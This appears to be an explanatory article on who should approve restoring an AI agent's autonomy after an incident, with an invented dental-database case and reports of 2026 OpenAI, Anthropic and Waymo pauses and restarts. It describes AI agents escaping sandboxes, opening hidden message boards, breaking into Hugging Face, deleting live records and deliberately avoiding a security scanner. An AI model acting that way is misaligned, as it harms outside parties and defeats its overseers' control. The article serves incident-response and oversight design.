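# Separation of duties when restoring an AI agent's autonomy after an incident

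## Containing an AI agent, restoring its autonomy, and who could approve

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions as well as producing text. It may edit files, run programs, send messages or change database records. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and maintain office systems, often with nobody watching each step. When an agent does damage, someone has to stop it, and later someone has to decide whether it may act freely again. Separation of duties, an old principle of bookkeeping and computer security, means dividing a task so that no one person controls all of its critical steps. After an incident, it would prevent the people who stopped and repaired the agent from also making the final decision on its return.

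Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find it among the leading companies too. OpenAI's definition requires a system that completes tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's requires a language model that directs its own steps and tool use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a broad definition: a compound software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions within an environment. A broad definition suits the problem of restarting agents after an incident, because a system needs only one tool that reaches live data to cause one.

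Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Their scale has five levels, each named for the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who drives the work. At the next three, the user is a collaborator who shares the work, a consultant who gives direction, and an approver who signs off consequential actions and clears obstacles. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The authors raise open questions about how to monitor such agents and design the switch, but not about who may turn the agent back on.

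They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on what an agent's tools let it do. An agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day unattended has high autonomy and low agency. People who stop an agent usually reduce both at once. A practical definition of "autonomy level" therefore needs to cover both by describing how much an agent may do without a person's approval, from drafting only to acting alone.

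### An invented incident, from detection to restart

Suppose a company sells booking software to dental clinics. Its coding agent fixes bugs and may run scripts on a test copy of the database without asking anyone. A developer tells it to clear out old test accounts. The agent finds a password in a forgotten configuration file, uses it to open the live database, treats several thousand dormant patient accounts as test data, and deletes them.

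The dental case is invented, but its main event is plausible. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. A deletion that fast finishes before anyone can object, so people get involved only once it is detected. In the dental example, an alarm on the number of records goes off and clinics start calling.

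The next step is containment, which means stopping an agent or cutting its permissions, access or tools so that an incident does not grow. The engineer on call cancels the password, halts the agent's running jobs and takes away its tools. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), guidance from a project of the standards body OASIS, recommends similar steps for agents, but only after taking forensic copies so that containment does not destroy the evidence. Two colleagues join the engineer, making three responders, the people who carry out containment and the first repair.

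They restore the deleted accounts from the previous night's backup, re-enter the morning's bookings by hand, remove the stray password and add a check that blocks large deletions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment from removal of the threat, because lifting containment before the threat is gone restores the original danger. The paper is about catastrophes, including AI systems that plant dormant copies of themselves, but the same order of steps applies to a dental database.

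An incomplete repair can also look finished. Suppose that before the deletion, the agent had noted in its long-term memory, which two other agents also read, that accounts without a recent login are test data. The responders have restored the customers' records but have not yet shown that the note and its effects are gone. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change through use, treats blocking an event, repairing a component and repairing that component's "descendants" as different outcomes. Anyone who claims to have repaired the descendants has to identify which were affected, test whether the bad influence is gone from them, and disclose what could not be inspected.

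A post-incident review is a structured inquiry, after containment, into what happened and what should change. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding it within one to two weeks of resolution and looking for faults in the system instead of someone to blame. At the dental company, the review shows that the agent had tried several other passwords during the previous month. The responders had first diagnosed the problem as a stray password, but an agent that looks for passwords will probably find another one.

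Restoration, the next step, means giving a contained agent back some or all of the autonomy it had before. The company does this in stages. For a week the agent may read code and logs but change nothing. It may then propose changes, with a developer approving each one, and finally it acts alone again.

The middle stage is stricter than Feng and colleagues' fourth level of autonomy, at which the user approves only some actions, but both have the same weakness. They warn that users who lose interest start to approve actions without reviewing them, and that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could exploit this to gain more autonomy. Two hundred approved actions are therefore good evidence about the agent only if the developer read them.

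The stages also do not all need the same scrutiny. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, uses the same five levels and applies stricter controls to the higher ones. By that logic, a company could let its responders grant read-only access on their own authority but require someone else to approve the last step. For that step it might also want a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed. It sets out the objectives the system must meet, the argument and evidence that it meets them, and the conditions under which the argument holds. Responders can write most of the safety case and have someone else judge it.

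### Who is involved, and what could bend their judgement

Here, an approver is a person who must consent before an agent's autonomy is restored. The approver consents to a change in what the agent may do from then on. In the five-level scale, an approver is instead a user who approves individual actions.

Several groups could supply an approver. The responders know the incident best. The team that built or runs the agent knows the system best, and may overlap with the responders. The business owner is the manager whose work depends on the agent and who answers for its results; at the dental company, that is the head of product. Larger companies have a safety or risk team that reports separately to senior management, and many have a change-advisory board, a group outside the working team that approves changes to live systems. Auditors, regulators and certifying bodies could supply an approver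 from outside the company. In a firm of twelve people, most of these groups are not separate, and there may be nobody who satisfies a rule requiring an uninvolved expert.

Part of the incident response may be automated. *AIR* (2026), a framework for agents built on large language models, puts detection, containment, recovery and eradication inside the agent's own operating loop. A rule that bars only the human responders from approving would still let such an agent resume work based on its own repair.

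Each group has different reasons to judge badly. The business owner wants the agent back because, while it is off, bugs pile up and developers do its work by hand. These costs come out of the owner's budget every day, whereas a second deletion may never happen. Even an honest owner could therefore find the evidence of repair slightly more convincing than it is.

Responders may trust their own diagnosis and repair too much. An engineer might decide within an hour that a stray password caused the incident, build a fix based on that diagnosis, and tell the managing director about it. When she tests the fix, she will tend to test for stray passwords. Psychologists call the more general pattern escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it themselves.

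Fear of blame pushes the same people in the other direction, toward keeping the agent off. The responder who signs the form will be blamed if the agent returns and deletes something else. If it stays off three months too long, the loss is spread across the company and nobody traces it to a signature. The responder therefore has good personal reasons to keep asking for one more test.

Barring responders from approval would therefore remove two opposing pressures, and whether restarts then came earlier or later would depend on which had been stronger. The pressures on the owner would remain. If the head of product decides instead of the engineers, the company has replaced people with mixed motives with someone whose motives consistently favour an early restart. A case for excluding the responders is therefore incomplete without a proposal for who would decide in their place.

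### Five ways to arrange the decision

| Arrangement | Whose consent restoration needs | What responders may do |
|---|---|---|
| Responders decide alone | The responders' | Grant or refuse |
| Added signature | The responders' and that of someone outside their group | Grant jointly, or refuse |
| Exclusion rule | That of someone outside their group | Give evidence and object |
| Exclusion rule with a veto | That of someone outside their group, if no responder blocks it | Give evidence, object and block |
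| Outside body | That of an organisation other than the company | Give evidence to that body |

None of these is the same as the four-eyes rule, which requires at least two people to approve an action. Two responders can satisfy that rule by approving each other's restart, even though neither brings fresh judgement. Under an exclusion rule, a single outsider who decides does bring fresh judgement, but one approval doesn't satisfy the four-eyes rule.

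Requiring both a responding engineer and a risk officer to sign keeps the responders' knowledge in the decision and makes them accountable for it. It can also cause diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because others share the task or the blame. The engineer may review less carefully because the risk officer will check, and the risk officer may sign because the engineer, who was there during the incident, already has.

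The exclusion rule makes clear who decides, but companies may misread it. Responders can't approve the restoration, but they can still give evidence and object. A company that wants to keep the roles separate may nevertheless stop inviting them to the meeting. At the dental company, the engineer on call had noticed failed logins in the log on the first morning and thought little of them. An approver who never speaks to her may not learn of them. When the rule is applied correctly, she gives evidence and can object in writing, though the approver may overrule her.

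A veto is the power to block restoration without the power to grant it. Responders who oppose the agent's return can keep it off under either an exclusion rule with a veto or an added signature. If they are unsure, an added signature still requires them to say yes, while a veto lets the restart go ahead if they stay silent. The veto guards against an approver who knows too little, but a responder who mainly fears blame can also use it to keep the agent off, unless the company sets a time limit on it or requires reasons.

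The nearest model for approval by an outside body is a proposal by Feng and colleagues for "autonomy certificates". A third party, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. Most repairs change at least one, so a repaired agent would often need its certificate renewed, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. The certificate sets only a maximum, so the company responsible for the agent would still need its own way to decide whether to allow that much autonomy.

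A company does better to choose its approval arrangement before anything goes wrong. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of open agent systems, recommends specifying recovery at deployment rather than improvising it after an incident. The review presents this as a guideline drawn from recurring patterns in the literature, not as a tested mechanism. The reasoning is still strong, because the people who would pick an approver after an incident have a stake in the approver's decision.

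### Where separation of duties comes from

Bookkeepers worked out separation of duties long before computers. The clerk who handles the cash should not keep the ledger, and the manager who orders goods should not also confirm their arrival and pay the bill. With duties split this way, a thief needs an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder applied a version of separation of duties to computing. Their principle of "separation of privilege" holds that, where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is better than a lock that needs one. They credited Roger Needham with seeing its relevance to computers two years earlier, and gave as examples the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. Once different people hold the keys,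 no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the lock. Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which applies just as directly to restarts, is that access should be refused unless there is an argument for granting it. On this view, a contained agent stays contained until someone makes the case for its return. Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings for designers and said they were not absolute rules.

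David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney introduced the accountants' version of separation of duties in 1987. They argued that military security was mainly about secrecy, while businesses cared more about preventing improper changes to records. Their basic rule was that a person who may create or certify a procedure for changing data may not run it on live data. Applied to a repair instead of a procedure, this comes close to an exclusion rule. Their paper led to a workshop at Bentley College in Massachusetts that October. Its sponsors included a part of the National Bureau of Standards, the US agency that later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

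Separation of duties is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards. AC-5 requires an organisation to decide which of its duties need separating, document them, and set access rights accordingly. NIST gives the example that staff who administer access should not also administer audits, but AC-5 itself does not mention restarting a system after an incident. A related control on two-person approval includes a caution about cases where safety depends on an immediate response. That caution applies strongly to containment, which one person should be able to carry out at any hour, and much less to restoration, which can usually wait for a second opinion, although the delay has drawbacks.

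NIST explains AC-5 as a safeguard against abuse of privileges and malevolent activity, and the bookkeepers worried first about theft. The engineer at the dental company, by contrast, intends no harm but may be wrong about her own repair. A safeguard that prevents fraud by making it require an accomplice does not automatically prevent a mistake that two sensible people would both make.

### The question, and the evidence on it

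Current guidance for AI incidents often leaves open whether a company should bar its responders from approving restoration or only require someone else's signature alongside theirs. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample table of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline. The table has no row for bringing one back online, although the recovery steps in the same document include "required approvals" and leadership approval at key stages.

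Few researchers have tested the question on AI agents, so most of the evidence comes from elsewhere. Case reports, such as those on OpenAI's restart in July 2026, can show who decided and on what grounds, but nobody can rerun the incident with a different approver. Laws, company policies and the restart rules of nuclear plants or stock exchanges record what experienced people thought prudent, but don't prove that it worked. Researchers can use a simple model of errors to calculate when a second approver is worth the delay, given assumptions about how often the two make the same mistake. Experiments can isolate a single cause, such as commitment to one's own earlier choice, but usually involve volunteers who have little to lose. Surveys collect staff's own accounts of their approval procedures. Field studies in banks, pollution audits and hospitals follow people whose jobs and money are at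 stake, but the workplaces often differ in much more than who approves.

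## AI agents restarted after incidents: case reports

In July 2026, OpenAI's staff repaired an internal service that its own agents had broken into, and the agents went back to work. Thirteen days later, the staff worked out that the agents had since broken into another company. OpenAI has described this restart in detail and has published accounts of two others from the same year. The cases from Anthropic and the robotaxi company Waymo are shorter.

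### OpenAI's restart in July 2026

The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation, which tests how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no intended route to the open internet. They could install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own systems. From May onwards, agents in training and testing also used Artifactory to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, though OpenAI had intended neither use. Most of the later damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards used in customers' versions because it wanted to measure the model's full ability.

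In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives the sequence, with some times to the minute.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | On-call responders trace odd network activity to agents using a message board, and advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident after an outage |
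| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt Artifactory comes online |
| 6 July, 12:56 | Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it fail |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new message board |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a server of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
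| 19 July | A security alert starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

Responders contained the incident quickly on 5 July. While recovering the service from its outage, they found signs that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running five hours and 26 minutes after opening the incident. During the rebuild and the following day, they removed a credential that many research workloads had shared, blocked the known vulnerable routes and limited the kinds of request agents could send. They also told JFrog about the flaw.

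These repairs restored the service but didn't change the model. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were open. It later found that agents had probed the systems around them increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the old messages as a side effect, but the agents soon had a new board. The dental company's responders made a similar mistake with their stray password.

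OpenAI does not say who, if anyone, approved the restart. Its technical report has only the sentence "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the mitigations were in place by then. The security team, the researchers who wanted the test results, or an executive above both may have given permission. Or nobody may have decided, and the evaluations started again once the service they depended on was working. The July restart therefore can't be confidently classified under any of the five approval arrangements, including the one in which responders decide alone.

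Within about a day of the restart, the agents had found a new route to the internet through previously unknown flaws. Looking for answers to their test, they used credentials that other people had left exposed online in a break-in at Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came eleven days after they had regained internet access.

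### Biased judgement or missing knowledge

The July restart can be read as a failure of judgement. The responders found a break-in, closed the way in and rebuilt the service in under six hours. Responders who have done this tend to trust their own diagnosis, and the repair closely matched it, giving a compromised service new credentials and fewer open routes. The decision of 27 June also supports this reading, because on-call staff knew about the message board and advised against stopping the run. Eight days later, anyone who had given that advice had a reason to see a faulty package service where an outsider might have seen a danger that staff had allowed to continue. If this is what happened, a fresh approver could have helped without any extra information, just by asking what else might explain the evidence.

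But the bias has to be inferred. OpenAI does not say whether the on-call staff of 27 June took part in the July response, or whether the July responders had any say in resuming the evaluations. It also does not describe anyone who raised a doubt and was overruled. Careful, unbiased people would also choose a quick restart if they believed they had dealt with an ordinary security flaw.

The evidence that leaders lacked information is more direct. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know that the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. Yet one internal team had seen both the board and the internet access in late May.

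A second approver would have closed that gap only if they already knew those facts or went looking for them. A risk officer who read the responders' summary on 7 July would have learned about a compromised service, a list of fixes and perhaps three failed attempts to reach the outside. Most people would have signed off on that information. Someone from the team that noticed the agents in May could have supplied the missing facts, but a rule requiring "someone outside the response group" would have led to that person only by luck.

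Having the facts would not have been enough either. The on-call staff on 27 June knew an important one, that agents were misusing an internal tool, but did not think it serious enough to stop the run. That judgment was not obviously foolish at the time, because the test asked agents to break into software. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

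An approver also could not have listed the flaws that the agents would exploit next, because nobody at OpenAI knew of them. But an approver who knew about the message board could have asked what the agents would do the next time they got stuck, instead of whether the responders had fixed this particular flaw, and could have made approval conditional on somebody watching the agents.

OpenAI already used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring available in July would probably have performed worse, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident and studied the agents' behaviour closely while doing so. Even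 so, requiring monitoring as a condition of the restart might have helped more than requiring another person's approval.

On the public record, missing knowledge explains more of the July failure than bias does. The two can also reinforce each other, since people who are sure of a diagnosis have little reason to ask other teams what they saw in May. To tell which was at fault, an investigator would need to know who approved the restart, what evidence that person had seen and what objections were raised. If the approver received the May warning and discounted it, the fault lay in their judgement, but if the warning never arrived, an equally uninformed outsider would have made very little difference. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who may approve a restart.

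### The slower restoration after the break-in

After 20 July OpenAI contained far more than it had two weeks before. It blocked the evaluation from running, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down every workload that used the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that the earlier sweep had missed. A company is not ready to discuss restoring an agent until it can list every running copy, no matter who would approve the restoration.

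OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a gradual restoration. The company first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited and more secure way of executing code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at publication, while staff looked for more evidence from smaller runs.

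This restart was very different from the one on 7 July. OpenAI writes that it came at great cost and delayed its research. The new monitors alone use about a fifth as much computing power as the models they watch. The company moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so other research was delayed more.

OpenAI reports that its repairs and investigation went through review by its established safety processes, which involve two senior bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company, makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. OpenAI does not report that either body had to consent before a given workload resumed. This kind of review gives the repair a fresh look, but it is weaker than requiring another signature, because an unconvinced reviewer can't necessarily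 stop the restart.

### A long-running model withdrawn and restored

Earlier that summer, OpenAI had withdrawn a different model from its own staff and then restored their access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this model, which OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods and put into limited, monitored internal use. The model did things that tests before deployment had not revealed. In one case, it was instructed to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them on a public code-sharing website. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private answers to the problem it was working on, and wrote openly that it was avoiding a security scanner.

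OpenAI responded by pausing internal access. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, wrote new tests based on the failures, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action alone. It then restored limited access. OpenAI writes that "we concluded" access could return, but it does not name an approver or give the dates of the pause.

To gather the evidence for that conclusion, staff switched on the new safeguards and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low-severity.

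A replay test is a sensible requirement before a restart because it checks the repair against real events, but it has weaknesses that an outside approver would be well placed to raise. OpenAI had used past failures to write its new tests, and it does not state whether the replays came from the same episodes. If they did, the replays were not an independent check on the safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, because the model acts partly at random and staff can't rebuild every situation exactly. When the model behaves well in a replay, the test can't show whether the monitor would have caught the misbehaviour. The company gives no figures, so readers cannot tell whether "considerably more" means most of the bad actions or a modest improvement on very few.

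The severity grades also deserve scrutiny. The misses that OpenAI counted as minor include a session in which the model explored other running machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another session, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to end, and only a timeout prevented this. The grades were part of the case for restoring access, but OpenAI does not explain who assigned them. Calling these misses minor is defensible because no harm followed, but someone waiting to use the model might well have graded the timed-out command differently from someone with no stake in restoring access.

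The user also faces a smaller version of the same decision whenever the new monitor pauses a session. The monitor can do this when it detects that the model may be crossing a boundary. It alerts the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. This separates containment from restoration, but the user who restores the session is also the person waiting for the result. Feng and colleagues' worry about users who approve without reading applies here too, and more strongly if false alarms are common. OpenAI has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt less often.

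By 20 July, several weeks after access was restored, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. On the day it published this finding, its responders were linking other agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Those agents were running in evaluations without such monitoring. An approval based on tests in one setting may be sound and still offer no protection in another.

### The pause of September 2026

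OpenAI's slower restoration after July did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and the automatic shutdown system failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had written that for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

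The upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were therefore insufficient, as *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported. They may still have helped with detection. In July the agents were on the internet for eleven days before an alert led to their discovery, while in September the alert came in a quarter of an hour. The September failure was in stopping the agents, and no rule about who approves a restart would have fixed that.

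Accounts differ slightly on when the pause began. The escape was on 20 September, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt training to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape and six days after the decision Condon reported.

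OpenAI said in advance that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. A public condition is better than none, but this one let OpenAI both set the standard and decide whether it had been met. Nobody outside the company could have used a test result to argue that it had restarted too soon. Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which is a firmer condition.

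The tests were more demanding than any OpenAI describes from early July. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, which staff fixed before training resumed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, groups the findings into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Internet access and forbidden communication had also been central to the July incident, so the agents were still finding similar flaws after two months of repairs by people who knew what had gone wrong.

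This is evidence about where separation helps. The attacking agents were assigned to break the environment, whereas its builders hoped it would hold. Using these agents separated testing a repair from making it, but did not change who approved it. On 7 July, the agents under evaluation had in effect run this test themselves, after the restart and against the real internet. OpenAI writes that it had tested and validated the July sandbox, so the difference between that testing and the attacking agents' may be how hard the testers tried.

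The attackers were still OpenAI's models, working for OpenAI, and OpenAI staff decided when the fixes were good enough. Reuters does not report who made the final decision. It does report a separate pilot review from earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate the safety of AI systems. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

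OpenAI resumed training without internet access and returned the models to internal use, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The agents thus got back less access than they had before, which makes a restart easier to approve and a mistake less harmful. Reuters' report from three weeks later mentions no new escape, which is mildly reassuring, although the July failure had taken nearly two weeks to come to light.

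### Anthropic and Waymo

On 2 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its advanced training because of concern about attacks by rogue agents. It was the second leading AI laboratory, after OpenAI, to disclose a pause for this reason. The case adds little on who should approve a restart, but it shows that two competing companies had to decide in the same summer when halted training could safely continue, each knowing that the other was still developing new models.

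Waymo's driverless cars stopped using freeways in November 2026. An outside regulator has the power both to restrict the cars and to reinstate them. Waymo's engineers can repair the software and present their evidence, but they cannot approve the result. This is the outside-body arrangement, but a strict rule that whoever stops a system may not restart it would disqualify the regulator, since it also imposes the restrictions.

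The risk of overconfidence comes mostly from making the diagnosis and the fix, and much less from stopping the system. A regulator that orders cars off the road has not written the new software, so it has no repair of its own to defend. A company could apply the same distinction internally. An engineer who only cancelled an agent's password is a reasonable candidate to approve its return, while a colleague who spent the next week on the repair is a weaker one. However, having stopped a system can make an approver too cautious. A regulator that has publicly called a system unsafe will look foolish if the system fails again after reinstatement, so it may ask for more proof than the risk justifies.

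### What case reports cannot show

None of these cases has a comparison group, and comparing OpenAI's July and October restarts cannot isolate the effect of who approved them. The approver's identity is unknown for July and unreported for October. OpenAI took longer and tested harder for the October restart, and has reported no similar disaster since. But between the two restarts it had also cut off internet access, extended its monitoring and come under heavy public attention, any of which could account for a better result.

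Published cases also lean towards restarts that came too early. The July restart became public after it had harmed another company, which announced the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. A bad restart that harms nobody outside the organisation may never become public, a good one is unlikely to be reported, and an agent kept off too long produces no incident. Anyone who learned only from published cases would therefore make approval stricter without seeing what is lost when agents are kept off too long. These cases also can't be used to estimate how often restarts fail. Reuters reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and the company has described only a few of those incidents in detail.

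Companies also write most of these accounts themselves, knowing that customers, regulators and possibly courts will read them. According to OpenAI's explanation of July, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, which reflects better on them than if they had known and gone ahead. The explanation may well be true, since it required the company to admit that other employees had seen the warning signs six weeks earlier, and people seldom invent such embarrassing facts. METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's account is still the only one of who decided to restart the evaluations and on what evidence.

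## Policies and laws on who may approve restarting an AI agent

After the July break-in, OpenAI promised to settle who decides what during an incident. Its August 2026 technical report lists the decisions, including pausing an activity, isolating systems, notifying the people affected and "approving restoration". The last item makes a restart a separate decision, which it may not have been in July. The promise does not specify who will approve a restart, or whether the people who ran the response can be among the approvers.

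The new protocol will become part of OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, summarises the plan. The summary covers detecting an incident, grading its severity, containing it, finding the root cause, reporting it and, "if needed", holding a retrospective. It does not cover when a stopped system may run again. The closest rule is for models covered by EU law. If a serious incident undermines OpenAI's grounds for calling such a model's risks acceptable, the company will reassess the risks and update its report on the model, but the rule does not require the model to stay switched off in the meantime.

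### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, names who makes decisions about deploying models, but not about restarting them after an incident. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

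If OpenAI used the same procedure for a restart, the final decision would usually fall to someone outside the response team, as under an exclusion rule. But the procedure would bar nobody, so the chief executive could assign the decision to the head of the response or to the head of the research programme that was waiting for the model. The advisory group's approval would not be required, and it could not veto the restart. The board can veto a decision or order a different course, but only after others have made the decision. In July the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

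Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI does require separation of duties for highly capable models when granting staff access to systems. For these models, it also wants several people to approve any change to critical infrastructure. Rebuilding Artifactory, the package service that the agents had broken into, could well count as such a change. But restarting the evaluations on the rebuilt service changed no infrastructure, so this rule would not have required a second person to approve the restart.

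OpenAI's rules on stopping are much clearer. OpenAI says the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams together, and these teams have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The people who respond to an alarm therefore also decide whether to dismiss it, and a run that has not been paused needs no approval to continue. A rule about restoration would not cover that decision, but a decision of this kind on 27 June let the agents keep using their message board.

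### The safety-case guidelines of September 2026

On 28 September, while training of its latest models was paused, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for frontier reinforcement learning. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (凤凰网, 2026), several senior managers should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The reviewers include the head of a research department or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The guidelines also call for another member of staff to write a dissent report. The senior managers in charge of a run are responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect both. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

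This arrangement is the closest of the five to an added signature. A run can be stopped from continuing by the head of safety, who is outside the training team, or by the research managers whose department is running it. Nobody is excluded, so the same research vice-president could be in charge of a run, answer for the response to an incident in it, and then review the safety case for continuing it.

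That overlap does less harm than it would if responders decided alone. A veto can only block, so a vice-president who wants the run to continue can't force it through over the head of safety's objection. The veto is a weaker check if silence counts as consent, because a busy reviewer who has not read the safety case has then in effect approved it. Making managers accountable for incident response gives them a reason to do the repair well, but also a reason to present it as finished.

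A dissent report can't block anything, but it puts objections in front of the reviewers, who can't later claim that nobody raised them. It depends on staff feeling free to disagree. Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's oversight bodies in October, a week after the company dismissed all three from its safety and alignment staff. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also defend their own conduct in the letter, so they are not neutral witnesses. But Wang had helped lead OpenAI's safety-case programme, and her warning is relevant to whether staff would write a frank dissent.

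The guidelines on training apply only to frontier reinforcement learning runs. These would include any run halted after an incident, but the July restart was of an evaluation, using a model that OpenAI had already trained. A company could therefore follow the guidelines fully and still restart a similar evaluation without a safety case.

凤凰网 reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' work, so that it can undo the effects. Such a record would help any approver, who might otherwise judge the contained model correctly but miss another model that had learned from it.

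### What must be true before a restart

The *Preparedness Framework* also requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, at which it could open up an entirely new route to severe harm. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. As with its promise in September to resume once it was confident of its safeguards, OpenAI sets its own standard. Here it may do so after the halt has begun, when the people writing the standard will be under pressure to restart.

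This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not yet done so. Some of Astra's training and evaluation went ahead under security requirements that OpenAI had drawn up in the preceding weeks, while many other workloads stayed paused until they met those requirements.

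Critics charge more broadly that no developer has published the conditions under which a halted system may resume. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and every policy in METR's original 2024 review used capability thresholds. These thresholds specify when a company should add safeguards or stop, but not how good a repair has to be.

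OpenAI says the field is not ready for firm standards. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. A pass mark set for one model might therefore be of little use for the next.

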